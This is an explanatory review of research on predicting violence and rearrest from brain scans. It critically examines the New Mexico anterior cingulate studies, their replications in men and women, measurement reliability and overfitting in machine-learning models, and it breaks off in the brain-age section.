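# Predicting violence, reoffending and antisocial behavior from brain measures

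## What is predicted, and with which measures

Neuroprediction is forecasting a person's later behavior from measures of brain structure or activity. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* defines the term to include forecasts of illness and of response to treatment, but much of the work concerns crime. Researchers scan prisoners or psychiatric patients and, some years later, check official records to see who reoffended. If the scans of those who reoffended differ reliably from the rest, a scan might one day help a judge or parole board decide whom to release.

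Forecasts of violence already influence legal decisions. *Neuroprediction, Violence, and the Law* (Nadelhoffer, Bibas and colleagues, 2010) describes three American settings where the stakes are very high: sentencing in death-penalty cases, involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital, and the detention of sex offenders after their sentences have ended. Officials there can easily look up a person's age and criminal record, and a trained assessor can add an interview and a psychometric test. Can brain measures predict violence or reoffending better than all of these together? A similar question would arise in choosing whose brain to copy for a whole brain emulation, a proposed computer model of one particular brain that would behave as that person does.

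Age is a good reason to insist on the comparison. Allen's 2021 dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, cites a US Sentencing Commission report in which police rearrested 67.6 percent of offenders who were 21 or younger at release, over eight years, and 13.4 percent of those who were 65 or older. Blood flow in the brain also tends to fall with age, as Delfin, Krona and colleagues (2019) point out in *Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients*. A scan could therefore separate likely from unlikely reoffenders only because it distinguishes younger people from older ones, and a date of birth gives that information at lower cost.

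### Which behavior counts

Nadelhoffer and colleagues take violence to mean homicide, aggravated assault, rape, robbery, arson and other crimes that cause physical injury. Researchers who follow offenders after release rarely see such acts, so they count new arrests, new convictions or returns to prison in official records. Rearrest is the usual outcome in this literature, but it misses the many crimes that lead to no arrest and includes some arrests of people who did nothing.

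Delfin and colleagues followed 44 Swedish forensic psychiatric patients, people whom a court had sent to hospital treatment after a crime, for about ten years on average. They counted only convictions, and they counted from the day of admission because some patients offend while still in care. Courts convicted 16 of the 44 (36 percent) of at least one crime, mostly theft, fraud, drunk driving or drug offenses, and seven (16 percent) of a violent crime. Seven cases are too few to model, so the researchers pooled all convictions. The study therefore tested whether brain scans predict crime in general, which doesn't show whether they predict violent crime.

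Allen tested whether activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active when people make errors, predicted rearrest in 290 men and 248 women. He found modest evidence that it predicted rearrest for felonies (serious crimes) in women and for violent felonies in men. The measure may work differently in the two sexes, or one or two results may have passed the statistical threshold by chance, since he tested several kinds of rearrest in each sex. Either way, "the scan predicts rearrest" is too loose a description of these results.

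Some studies relate brain measures to scores for aggression or psychopathy instead of official records. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial conduct. Predicting these scores is even further from predicting crime. An aggression score may combine people who lash out when provoked with people who plan their aggression, and *Imaging Violence in Schizophrenia*, a review of MRI studies, recommends that researchers separate the two because their neurobiology differs. Psychopathy also doesn't always lead to arrest. *Born this way?* summarizes work by Yang and colleagues, who compared "successful" psychopaths with "unsuccessful" ones who had arrest histories. They found reduced gray matter in the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes) only in the unsuccessful group, so this reduction might have more to do with getting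 caught than with being a psychopath.

### Judging risk without a scan

The oldest method, in which a psychiatrist or psychologist interviews the person and gives an opinion, has a poor record. In 1974 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that psychologists were not competent to predict violent reoffending. Nadelhoffer and colleagues recount *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas death-penalty case in which two psychiatrists who had never met Thomas Barefoot testified that he would be violent again. One of them put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such clinical predictions were typically wrong two times out of three, but the Court let the testimony stand. Allen, citing later work, reports that clinical interviews predict rearrest little better than chance.

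Risk assessment tools replace or guide that opinion with a fixed list of factors, often with points for each. Monahan (2006), in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment*, writes that behavioral scientists had known for fifty years that statistical methods far outperform unstructured judgment, but that usable instruments for violence came much later. He discusses the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the HCR-20 (20 historical, clinical and risk-management items) and the Classification of Violence Risk software. He groups common risk factors by what the person is (age, sex, personality), what he has (a mental disorder, an addiction), what he has done (earlier crime and violence) and what others have done to him (a damaging family, victimization). Allen instead separates static factors such as criminal history, which treatment cannot change, from dynamic ones such as substance abuse and social support.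 By his count, the most common tools are 63 to 74 percent accurate, and a brain scan would have to be more accurate than that to improve on them.

Nearly every study of brains and crime uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a list of 20 traits. A trained assessor rates each trait 0, 1 or 2 after a semi-structured interview and a reading of the person's institutional file, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30, but *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* explains that researchers who work from files alone have used about 25 because file ratings run slightly low for high scorers. Most researchers now treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. Raters agree fairly well. In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, a second rating of about a sixth of the sample gave an agreement coefficient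 of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

Eighteen of the items fall into two factors, which *Rational, emotional, or both?* lists in full. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits: superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow feeling, lack of empathy, and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle, including proneness to boredom, parasitic habits, poor behavioral control, juvenile delinquency, revoked conditional release, and criminal versatility. The other two items count only toward the total score.

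Much of the research that Allen reviews suggests that factor 2 predicts reoffending better than factor 1. This is not very surprising, because several factor 2 items record past offending, which is among the strongest known predictors of further offending. Some psychologists prefer a three-factor version that leaves out almost all the criminal items. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* describes the view behind this version, that crime is a consequence of psychopathy rather than part of its core. Whether to include the criminal items matters a good deal for brain research, because a correlation between a brain scan and a total PCL-R score might reflect coldness toward other people or a long criminal record.

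### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which occur because active brain tissue draws more blood. It is therefore a delayed and indirect measure of nerve cell firing. In the studies of rearrest, prisoners usually do a go/no-go task in the scanner, where they must press a button for a frequent letter and hold back for a rare one. Researchers then subtract the brain's response to correct presses from its response to wrong presses and call the difference error-monitoring activity.

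Structural MRI uses the same machine to measure the size, shape and position of brain regions and the volume of gray matter, the tissue that holds most nerve-cell bodies. The person does no task during the scan.

Single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) maps blood flow with a radioactive tracer. In the Swedish study, staff injected the tracer while the patient lay awake and quiet. It lodged in brain cells in proportion to blood flow and stayed there for hours, so a camera could later record what blood flow had been just after the injection. Because the resolution was only about 9 millimeters, Delfin and colleagues used just eight large regions. They also warn that antipsychotic drugs, which many such patients take, change blood flow.

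Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage through electrodes on the scalp. It times brain activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. When people press the wrong button, the recording shows two deflections. Researchers take the earlier one, the error-related negativity, as a sign of automatic error detection, and link the later one, the error positivity (Pe), to more conscious processing of the mistake.

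Heart rate and skin conductance are measured on the body, but they partly reflect the activity of the nervous system that controls it. Researchers measure heart rate at rest or the variation in time between beats. To measure skin conductance, they pass a tiny current between two points on the hand. Arousal activates the sweat glands, and sweat conducts electricity, so conductance rises when something startles or frightens the person.

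All of these measures are indirect. Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, add that a scan may reveal a lasting abnormality but cannot show the temporary state a person was in during an offense.

### How researchers score a forecast

A *hazard ratio* compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups. If police arrest 2 of every 100 men still free in one group each month, and 3 of every 100 in another, the hazard ratio for the second group relative to the first is 1.5. For a measure such as age, the ratio depends on the unit, so a ratio of 1.05 for each year younger compounds to about 1.63 for a man ten years younger.

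The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. If ten men reoffended and ten did not, there are 100 ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. A model that gives the reoffender the higher score in 70 of those pairs has an AUC of 0.70. Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.50. Experts disagree about how to describe AUC values. Delfin and colleagues cite one convention in which 0.71 corresponds to a large effect, and another in which 0.60 to 0.70 is modest and 0.80 to 0.90 is only moderate.

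The *base rate* is the share of the group in which the event happens. Among the Swedish patients, the base rate of violent convictions was 7 in 44. Predicting "no violence" for every patient would have been correct for 84 percent of them without identifying any of the violent ones, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate.

*Incremental validity* is what a new measure adds to cheaper predictors. Delfin and colleagues first built a model from known risk factors such as age, earlier crime, substance use and psychopathic traits, which had an AUC of 0.69. Adding blood-flow measures raised the AUC to 0.81 and accuracy from 64 to 82 percent. That gain is large, but the baseline was weak, because 28 of the 44 patients were never convicted again and forecasting "no crime" for everybody would also have been right 64 percent of the time. Extra information does not always help. For the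 452 female forensic patients in *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders*, the HCR-20 alone had an AUC of 0.768 for violent reoffending, and adding a supplement written for women lowered it slightly to 0.734.

*Cross-validation* checks whether a model can predict outcomes for people whose data were not used to fit it. This matters because a standard regression with twenty people and twenty brain measures can reproduce every outcome exactly, even if the measures are random numbers. A researcher might split 100 people into ten groups of ten, fit the model on 90, test it on the other ten, and repeat until everyone has been tested. In *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020) advise against attempting prediction with fewer than several hundred observations, and they prefer splits of this kind to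 leaving out one person at a time. Delfin and colleagues used a related check, scoring each patient only with the parts of the model fitted without his data. But they had 44 patients, so one more correct prediction raises the accuracy by more than two percentage points.

In an *out-of-sample test*, the researcher takes the finished model and, without changing it, applies it to people whose data were not used to build it. If a model has an AUC of 0.75 in the prison where it was built and 0.60 on 300 men from another prison, 0.60 is the better guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

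### From a group difference to a forecast

Headlines about the criminal brain often rest on an average difference between violent offenders and other people. By the convention that Delfin and colleagues cite, even a large average difference gives an AUC of about 0.71, which means the measure would rank a random offender and a random comparison person in the wrong order about 29 times in 100. Many of the reported differences are smaller or less stable. *Imaging Violence in Schizophrenia* calls the differences in its field subtle and inconsistent, and concludes that they are not yet usable in forensic evaluations.

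A brain measure that is lower on average in offenders than in other people can still be higher in the offenders who go on to reoffend. Two earlier studies cited in *Neurocognitive predictors of treatment completion and daytime activities at follow-up* found a smaller Pe in offenders than in healthy people. But when Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015) followed 45 imprisoned men in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*, a larger Pe was associated with later rearrest. The link between gray matter and impulsivity also differs in direction between groups. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* compared published findings for the frontal cortex. In healthy adults, seven of 11 reported locations had less gray matter in more impulsive people, while in psychopathy samples all 22 had more gray matter in people with higher factor 2 scores. The two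 literatures measured impulsivity differently, which may explain part of the reversal.

Prediction within a study sample is a stronger claim because the scan comes before the outcome, but it doesn't establish how much the scan helps with any one person. In *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013) followed 96 released offenders. Those in the lower half for anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) activity had a 60 percent likelihood of rearrest, against 46 percent for the upper half, according to Discover's *Brain scans predict criminals' likelihood of rearrest*. Forecasting rearrest for only the lower half would have been right for 57 percent of the offenders, compared with 53 percent if rearrest had been forecast for everybody.

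To claim that a measure predicts outcomes for new individuals, researchers need to test it out of sample and compare it with a fair alternative. *Using the biopsychosocial model for identifying subgroups of detained juveniles* applied a finished model to 76 juveniles who were not used to build it, and the model sorted 70 of them correctly into no reoffending, non-violent reoffending and violent reoffending. Without the neurobiological predictors, it sorted only seven correctly, because it forecast reoffending for all 76. This is a weak comparison, since 53 of the juveniles had not reoffended and a forecast of "no reoffending" for everyone would have been correct for those 53. The 76 were also the juveniles whose follow-up had been too short for the main analysis, so some of the 53 may not have had time to reoffend.

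## Scans of prisoners before release and their later rearrests

The best-known evidence that a brain scan can predict rearrest comes from two state prisons in New Mexico. The neuroscientist Kent Kiehl and his group brought a mobile MRI scanner onto the prison grounds, scanned men before their release, and later searched arrest records for their names. Aharoni and colleagues published the first results in 2013. Much of the later work uses the same task, the same brain region or the same men, so the details of the 2013 study matter for most later studies.

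### The 2013 study

The 96 men were between 20 and 52 years old and earned a dollar an hour for taking part, the usual rate for prison work. The researchers excluded men with traumatic brain injuries, psychosis or an IQ of 70 or less. In the scanner, each man did the go/no-go task with letters that stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second. He was supposed to press a button for X, which made up 84 percent of the letters, and not for K, which made up the rest. Because X came up so often, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the K's, or roughly 20 errors per man over two runs of 246 letters each.

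A scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks, and a researcher who searches all of them for the block that best separates rearrested men from the rest will always find one. Aharoni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the region beforehand, from scans of 102 non-offenders from the area of Hartford, Connecticut, who did the same task. They found the point in the ACC where errors raised the non-offenders' activity the most, drew a sphere with a radius of 14 millimeters around it, and averaged each prisoner's error-monitoring activity inside the sphere, which gave one number per man. Their control was a second sphere farther forward in the frontal lobes, where the task had produced no extra activity in the non-offenders.

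The men left prison from 2007 onward. In the summer of 2011, after an average follow-up of 34.5 months, a background-check company searched national, state and county records for them. The researchers ignored minor parole and probation violations. Police had rearrested about 53 percent of the men. Of the whole sample, 41.7 percent were rearrested for nonviolent crimes and 9.4 percent for violent ones. The violent group was only nine men, which the researchers rightly decided was too few to analyze separately. The study therefore doesn't show whether the scans can predict violence, which is what courts usually care about most.

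To relate the scans to rearrest, the researchers used Cox regression, which models the rate of rearrest among men who are still free:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Here *h(t)* is the rate at time *t* after release, *h₀(t)* is a baseline rate that all the men share, and each *x* is a predictor such as age or ACC activity. The regression estimates the *b* values, and exp(*b*) is the hazard ratio for one unit of that predictor. The method suits these data because the men had different amounts of time in which to reoffend. If a man had been free for 20 months without an arrest when the records ended, the regression includes those 20 months but does not treat him as someone who was never arrested afterward.

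| Region | Rearrest for | Other predictors | Hazard ratio per unit of activity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | Any crime | None | 0.72 | 0.53–0.97 |
| ACC | Any crime | Seven | 0.51 | 0.34–0.76 |
| ACC | Nonviolent crime | Seven | 0.41 | 0.26–0.67 |
| Control region | Any crime | Seven | 0.86 | 0.69–1.08 |

(The 0.86 follows from the published coefficient of −0.15. The original table has 0.20 in that cell, which is the p-value from the same row.)

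The seven other predictors were age at release, the two PCL-R factors, the interaction of those factors, alcohol problems, drug problems, and the error rate on the task. A hazard ratio of 0.51 means that if two men match on all seven and one has ACC activity one unit higher, police rearrest the man with higher activity at about half the rate of the other. The claim that low-activity men are "twice as likely" to be rearrested comes from this ratio. But a unit is an amount of scanner signal with no natural meaning. The rearrest rates of 60 and 46 percent for the lower and upper halves of the group are easier to interpret, as are the average times until rearrest, about 25 and 32 months.

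The gap between the halves was wider for nonviolent crime. *Are Cognitive Factors Related to Criminal Reoffending?* (2013), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous neuroscience blogger Neurocritic, found that 52 percent of the lower half were rearrested for a nonviolent crime, compared with 31 percent of the upper half. The reanalysis used each man's data, which Aharoni and colleagues had put online. Even so, predicting a nonviolent rearrest for everyone in the lower half and nobody in the upper half would have been right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a nonviolent crime.

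The hazard ratio moved further from 1, from 0.72 to 0.51, when the researchers added the other predictors. Adding predictors usually moves it closer to 1, because age or criminal history explains part of the apparent brain effect. Differences in age or personality may have been hiding some of the ACC's effect. The change could also have arisen because the two models describe slightly different groups, since ten of the men had not completed all the assessments.

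Activity in the control region did not predict rearrest, which counts in the study's favor. If rearrested men simply had weaker brain signals everywhere, perhaps because they moved more in the scanner or paid less attention, it should have. However, a significant result in one region and a nonsignificant one in another do not prove that the regions differ. The two intervals overlap a little, and Aharoni and colleagues did not test the difference directly.

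A bigger problem is that the seven predictors are a weak baseline. The researchers left out the number of earlier arrests because it already counts toward the PCL-R factor 2 score. Drug problems could not distinguish the men very well, since 87 percent had been dependent on at least one drug. The comparison also included none of the standard risk assessment tools. The study therefore shows that ACC activity improved prediction beyond age and a psychopathy rating in these men, but not that adding a scan would improve predictions from a tool that a parole board might already use. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain markers alone could ever outperform existing tools, though they thought a combination might do better.

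### A sign that looks wrong

The 2013 paper reports a hazard ratio of 0.11 for PCL-R factor 2, and 0.03 for nonviolent crime. Taken literally, this means that men with the most impulsive and antisocial histories were by far the least likely to return to crime. Neurocritic found the same pattern in the raw file, where the rearrested men had significantly lower factor 2 scores, and called it the most puzzling part of the data.

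The hazard ratio for factor 2 is probably below 1 because the scores were transformed. Allen, who worked with the same data, notes in his dissertation that he reflected the factor 2 scores and took their logarithm to make the distribution more even. Reflecting means subtracting each score from a number just above the highest one, so the men with the highest scores get the lowest transformed values. This flips the sign of the coefficient, so a hazard ratio below 1 means that high factor 2 scores go with earlier rearrest. The untransformed scores support this explanation. In the 45 of these men whom Steele and colleagues studied, the average factor 2 score was 15.2 among those rearrested and 13.4 among the others, yet the coefficient in their regression is negative.

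So factor 2 very likely behaved in the 2013 study as it does in most other research. Because of the transformation, comparing the 0.11 for factor 2 with the 0.51 for the ACC also doesn't show which is the stronger predictor. If the logarithm is to base 10, as in Allen's analysis, one unit of the transformed score is a tenfold change in the original score.

### Does a weak error signal mean poor learning?

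Aharoni and colleagues had a theory for why the ACC should matter. When a person makes a mistake, the basal ganglia and the lower part of the frontal lobes detect it. The ACC passes this information to the areas that plan movement, which adjust what the person does next. Animals with damage to the ACC have difficulty learning to regulate their behavior, and people with damage there can become disinhibited, apathetic and aggressive. In healthy adults, stronger ACC activity during difficult trials predicts better control on later ones. If a man's error signal is weak, he may not learn much from his mistakes, and prison may not change what he does after release.

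If a weak ACC signal leads to rearrest through poor control over behavior, men with lower ACC activity should have made more errors on the task, and men who made more errors should have been rearrested more often. The data slightly support the first prediction. Men with lower activity did make more errors, although activity accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in error rates after controlling for age. But the error rate did not predict rearrest (p = 0.41 for any crime and 0.66 for nonviolent crime). Neurocritic compared the 40 men rearrested for nonviolent crimes with the other 56 and found that the rearrested men tended to make more errors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09) and became weaker after controlling for age. The prisoners as a whole made about as many errors (25 percent) as 14 healthy volunteers who had done a very similar task in an earlier study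 (23.7 percent).

Counting errors may be a crude way to measure control, since two men can each press wrongly 20 times while one registers every slip and the other hardly notices. Aharoni and colleagues make this argument, and they suggest that scanning may have an advantage because ACC activity predicted rearrest independently of the error rate. They could be right, but then the claim about learning needs its own evidence. People normally slow down after a mistake, so Neurocritic suggests checking whether the men who were later rearrested slowed down less. Neurocritic also suggests that the weak signal might reflect indifference. Studies of brain waves show a larger error signal when the experimenter stresses accuracy, so a man who doesn't care whether he presses the right button for a dollar an hour might show a weak signal even if his error-monitoring system works normally. Such indifference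 might still go along with reoffending, but it's not the same as being unable to learn, and a treatment designed to sharpen error detection probably wouldn't help with it.

Reaction times should help decide between these readings, since impulsive errors are usually fast, but the published figures conflict. Neurocritic calculated from the public file that the men were slightly slower when they pressed wrongly (358 milliseconds) than when they pressed correctly (346). Steele and colleagues report 359 milliseconds for errors and 599 for correct presses during the scans of 45 of the original 96 men. For both averages for correct presses to be right, the other 51 men would have had to average about 120 milliseconds, which is faster than people can respond to a letter. One of the two sets of figures must contain a mistake, and only Steele and colleagues' figures fit the idea of impulsive errors.

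### More analyses of the same men

*Predictive accuracy in the neuroprediction of rearrest*, a second paper by Aharoni's group, published in 2014, used the same sample but a shorter list of predictors: age at release, the two PCL-R factors, their interaction and ACC activity. According to Allen, the model had an AUC above 0.75 with ACC activity and 0.68 without it. Later papers copy this list and leave out the error rate, partly because adding it made the models overfit to quirks of the sample.

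Steele and colleagues then analyzed data from the 45 men who had also done the task in a separate session with electrodes on their scalps. Their best model was a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, and they cross-validated it by leaving out one man at a time. It identified 83 percent of the men who were rearrested and 71 percent of those who were not, for an overall accuracy of 78 percent. The 83 percent figure is often cited in this field as the model's accuracy.

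The percentages correspond to 32 correct forecasts out of 41, since some men lacked data. A model with age, psychopathy ratings and drug and alcohol history got 25 right, seven fewer than the model with brain measures. But 32 was the best result from 11 versions of the model, each with a different mix of predictors, and picking the best of 11 on so few men usually overstates its accuracy. Adding age and the other known risk factors to the brain measures lowered the score from 32 to 30. Those factors do predict rearrest in much larger groups, so the drop suggests that the model didn't have enough men to learn from. Oddly, the percentages for the support vector machines only work out if 24 of the 41 men were rearrested and 17 were not, while the logistic regressions in the same paper used 21 and 20.

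The ACC alone did not significantly predict time to rearrest in this smaller group (p = 0.161), and it fell just short of significance when the model included age, psychopathy and drug history (p = 0.066). Most of the predictive power came from the scalp recordings, particularly a component that corresponds to the error positivity. In one regression this component had an odds ratio of 82, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 2,712. This suggests that the component is associated with higher odds of rearrest, but the interval is so wide that the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

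Allen reanalyzed data from the original men twice in his dissertation. He first used scans of 442 other prisoners, about two-thirds of them women, to choose a new point in the ACC, about 9 millimeters from the old one. He then tested activity around the new point in 95 of the original 96 men. The hazard ratio for nonviolent rearrest was about 0.58, in the same direction as the 0.41 found in 2013 but weaker, and the AUC rose from 0.676 to 0.715. The link was no longer significant without the other predictors. Activity in the insula did almost as well, but it correlated at 0.72 with ACC activity, so it adds little separate evidence.

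For the other analysis, Allen used a five-minute scan in which 91 of the same men lay still and looked at a cross. How closely activity in the ACC and the insula rose and fell together also predicted nonviolent rearrest, raising the AUC from 0.683 to 0.714. When he included error-monitoring activity as well, the link weakened to p = 0.054. In the results, men whose activity in the two regions moved in opposite directions were more likely to be rearrested, but in the discussion Allen describes the reverse.

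Including the 2013 paper, there are five positive analyses, all based on the same 50 or so rearrests, so they are closer to one result analyzed in five ways than to five confirmations. Using 442 new prisoners to choose the point in the brain was sensible, but they contributed no arrest data, so this doesn't make the forecast more independent. If these 96 men were unusual in some way, or if chance put more low-activity men among those rearrested, all five analyses would be affected.

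### Tests on other prisoners

Kiehl's group had more scans. Neurocritic quotes Kiehl as saying in 2013 that they had scanned 3,000 inmates and that "This is just the first 100." A test on new people was therefore mostly a matter of waiting for some of them to be released and arrested again. (In the same remarks, Kiehl was not convinced that this kind of scan would ever be useful for judging individual criminals.)

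Allen ran the test with 290 men and 248 women from the same project. He kept the sphere that Aharoni and colleagues had defined using the 102 non-offenders and the shorter list of predictors, and looked at felony arrests within four years of release. The analyses covered 183 to 213 men, depending on the type of felony. With the other predictors in the model, ACC activity did not predict men's rearrest for felonies overall, nonviolent felonies or violent felonies. Age and at least one psychopathy measure contributed in all three analyses, but only marginally for nonviolent felonies.

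The nonviolent result is the most important of these, because the 2013 effect was strongest for nonviolent crime. The new group of 183 men was about twice the size of the old one, so a true hazard ratio anywhere near 0.41 should have been detectable, unless police rearrested very few of the new men. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because with few people only a large estimate reaches significance. It would not be surprising if this had happened in 2013. Allen's modest evidence about violent felonies in men comes from a supplementary analysis of longer-term risk, where the effect was marginal.

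In women, ACC activity did predict nonviolent rearrest (p = 0.046), but Allen used one-tailed tests throughout this part of the dissertation. A two-tailed test checks for an effect in either direction, while a one-tailed test checks only one direction, chosen beforehand, and halves the p-value if the effect goes that way. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

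The other is that the effect in women went the opposite way from the one in men. In 2013, men with low activity were rearrested sooner, and here it was the women with high activity. A one-tailed test in the direction of the earlier finding would have found no support whatsoever. One could defend a test in the other direction, since Allen cites a study in which error-monitoring activity went with lower impulsivity in men and higher impulsivity in women. But the predictions that he wrote down were only that the ACC would add something to the other risk factors, in both sexes, and a prediction without a direction calls for a two-tailed test. (For the men, the one-tailed tests make the null result slightly more convincing, since they made a significant finding in the expected direction easier to get.)

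Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, published the women's results with two-tailed tests and a longer follow-up, averaging six years and nine months. The result held up better than the dissertation would suggest. Of the 248 women, 79 had a nonviolent felony rearrest, and the hazard ratio for such a rearrest was 1.40 per unit of ACC activity (interval 1.06 to 1.84, p = 0.018). The association was weaker for felonies in general (p = 0.088), and ACC activity did not predict arrests of all kinds combined. Only 29 women had a violent felony rearrest, too few to analyze. The article covers only the women, so readers could easily miss the null result in the larger group of men.

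Allen and colleagues describe their findings as directly replicating the earlier work in men. This seems too generous. They did find that the same spot in the brain carries some information about the same outcome, but the sign changed, and the sign is what a forecaster needs. Suppose a parole board in 2014 had taken the formula from the New Mexico men and applied it to these women. It would have marked down the risk of women with high ACC activity, who were in fact the ones more likely to be rearrested, and the scan would have made its forecasts worse. (At one point in the discussion the article itself slips and says that lower activity went with rearrest in women, contradicting its own table.)

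Allen carried over the location of the sphere and the list of predictors but re-estimated all the coefficients from the new data, so neither the dissertation nor the article applied a finished formula. This is stricter than searching the whole brain for a new region but looser than a true out-of-sample test. The AUC rose from 0.681 to 0.695 in the dissertation and from 0.683 to 0.701 in the article, but the models were fitted to the same women they ranked. An extra predictor will often raise the AUC a little under those conditions, even if it is useless. Taken at face value, the gain in the dissertation amounts to 14 more correctly ordered pairs of women in every 1,000.

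There may be a real difference between the sexes. Allen and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that high activity might reflect anxiety, because women are more prone to anxiety in a scanner and task-induced stress raises ACC activity more in women than in men. But activity was unrelated to the women's anxiety scores. The second was borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable mood and impulsive behavior and is more common among imprisoned women than among men. Women with more borderline traits had higher error-monitoring activity, but this could not by itself account for the link with rearrest.

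In 2021 Zijlmans and colleagues tested a third sample, of 127 young men, and, as Allen reports, also found no relation between ACC error-monitoring activity by itself and rearrest. Allen and colleagues suggest that age may be the reason, since adolescents and young adults generally have weaker error-monitoring activity. That explanation is reasonable, but it would severely limit the marker's usefulness, because young men are the group that police rearrest most often.

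The effect appeared in the first 96 men, was absent in about 200 later men from the same prison project and in 127 young men, and appeared reversed in 248 women. Differences in sex and age could explain the results in the women and the young men. The absence of the effect in the dissertation's adult men would need another explanation, because they came from the same project as the first 96, did the same task and had the same region measured. A marker with little or no real connection to rearrest would also produce a mixture of low, null and high results, with no special explanation needed for any of them. The result in women is strong enough to be worth testing again in new women, with the direction stated in advance.

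### One scan per person

Aharoni and colleagues wrote that researchers would have to demonstrate test-retest reliability, meaning that a man scanned twice a month apart would get roughly the same score, before anyone could have enough confidence in the effect. They checked their results by bootstrapping, which means drawing 9,999 new samples from the men they already had and repeating the regression on each. This shows how far the result depends on a few particular men, but it can't show whether a man's score would be the same next month, because his one original score is used in every sample that includes him.

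There is good evidence that the task activates the ACC in groups. The peak response to errors was in almost the same place in the 102 non-offenders, the 96 men, the 442 prisoners whom Allen used to choose his new point, and the 248 women. This consistency does not show that individual scores are reliable. If errors raise ACC activity by a similar amount in nearly everybody, the group average will be very stable, but the small differences between people, which are all a forecast can use, may be mostly noise.

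The small number of errors makes this worse. Each man's score is based on about 20 errors, and the women made only 8.45 on average. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so, other things being equal, the part of a woman's score that comes from her errors should be about one and a half times as noisy as a man's. For the same reason, people who do the task well get less accurate scores than people who do it badly.

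Suppose a researcher divided people into a low-scoring half and a high-scoring half, as in the 2013 comparison, and then scanned them again. If the scores from the two scans correlated at 0.8, which would be good reliability, about 20 percent of people would land in a different half the second time. At a correlation of 0.4, about 37 percent would, and with no correlation, 50 percent would. These correlations are illustrations, not measurements of this task. A judge relying on such a split would need to know which correlation is closest to the task's actual reliability.

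Low reliability would also weaken the correlation a study observes between the scan and rearrest. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so at a reliability of 0.4 it would be about 63 percent of the true one. This could partly explain why the effect disappeared in the later men, which is a reason not to give up on the theory yet. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the scan, because they would have to judge each person by the noisy score. Researchers could measure the reliability quickly, without waiting years for rearrests. They could scan a hundred prisoners twice, a few weeks apart, and check whether the same men score low both times.

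## Brain age and machine-learning models of reoffending

The studies of error-monitoring activity reduced each scan to one number, taken from a region the researchers had picked beforehand. Machine-learning studies start with dozens or thousands of numbers per person and use an algorithm to find the combination that best separates the people who reoffended from the rest. This may reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, but it also makes it easy to find patterns that exist only in the sample, and several published studies don't do enough to rule this out.

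### How researchers build and test a model

Researchers start with brain scans of people whose later arrests or convictions they already know. Software extracts *features* from each scan, such as the volume of gray matter in a region, the blood flow in a lobe, or how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together. An algorithm then uses data from some of these people, the training set, to fit a formula that predicts the outcomes from the features. The researchers test the formula on the people they held back, using cross-validation if the sample is small.

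To measure a brain scan's incremental validity, meaning how much it improves prediction, researchers also need a good model built from ordinary risk factors alone. If that model leaves out the criminal record, or includes only whether a person has one, the scan may get credit for information already in the record.

A small example shows how the testing can go wrong. Suppose a researcher studies ten men, five of whom were later rearrested, using 100 "brain measures" that are really coins. He tosses each coin once for every man and counts heads as a forecast of rearrest. Any one coin has only about a 1 percent chance of being right about nine or more of the men, but there is roughly a two in three chance that at least one of the 100 coins will be. If one is, he can keep that coin and report an accuracy of at least 90 percent. Cross-validating only the chosen coin doesn't help, because he chose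 it using the results for all ten men, including whichever man he now holds out. On new men, it would be right about half the time.

To avoid this, he should set one man aside before looking at any coins, pick the coin that does best on the other nine, check it on the man he set aside, and repeat the procedure for each man. The chosen coin has an even chance of being right about the tenth man, so the accuracy comes out near 50 percent, as it should. The mistake in the first version is called *leakage*, because information about the test cases leaked into the model. It leads to *overfitting*, in which the model learns chance patterns in one sample. The same thing happens when researchers try many versions of a model and report the best, as in the study of 45 New Mexico men.

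### Can the brain's age replace the date of birth?

*Age of gray matters* (Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) starts from the strong link between age and reoffending. People's brains mature and decline at different speeds, so two men of 25 may not be equally likely to reoffend. A man's brain age, estimated from a scan, might therefore predict rearrest better than his actual age.

The researchers first modeled how gray matter varies with age in 1,332 male offenders between 12 and 65 years old. They used independent component analysis, which finds sets of brain areas where the amount of gray matter tends to vary together from person to person. It produced 30 components for gray matter volume and 30 for gray matter density, and each man got a score on each one. Nineteen components of each type were related to age. The volume components accounted for 68 percent of the variation in age, and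 the density components for 71 percent. In 93 other men, the figures were 59 and 67 percent, so the link held up well.

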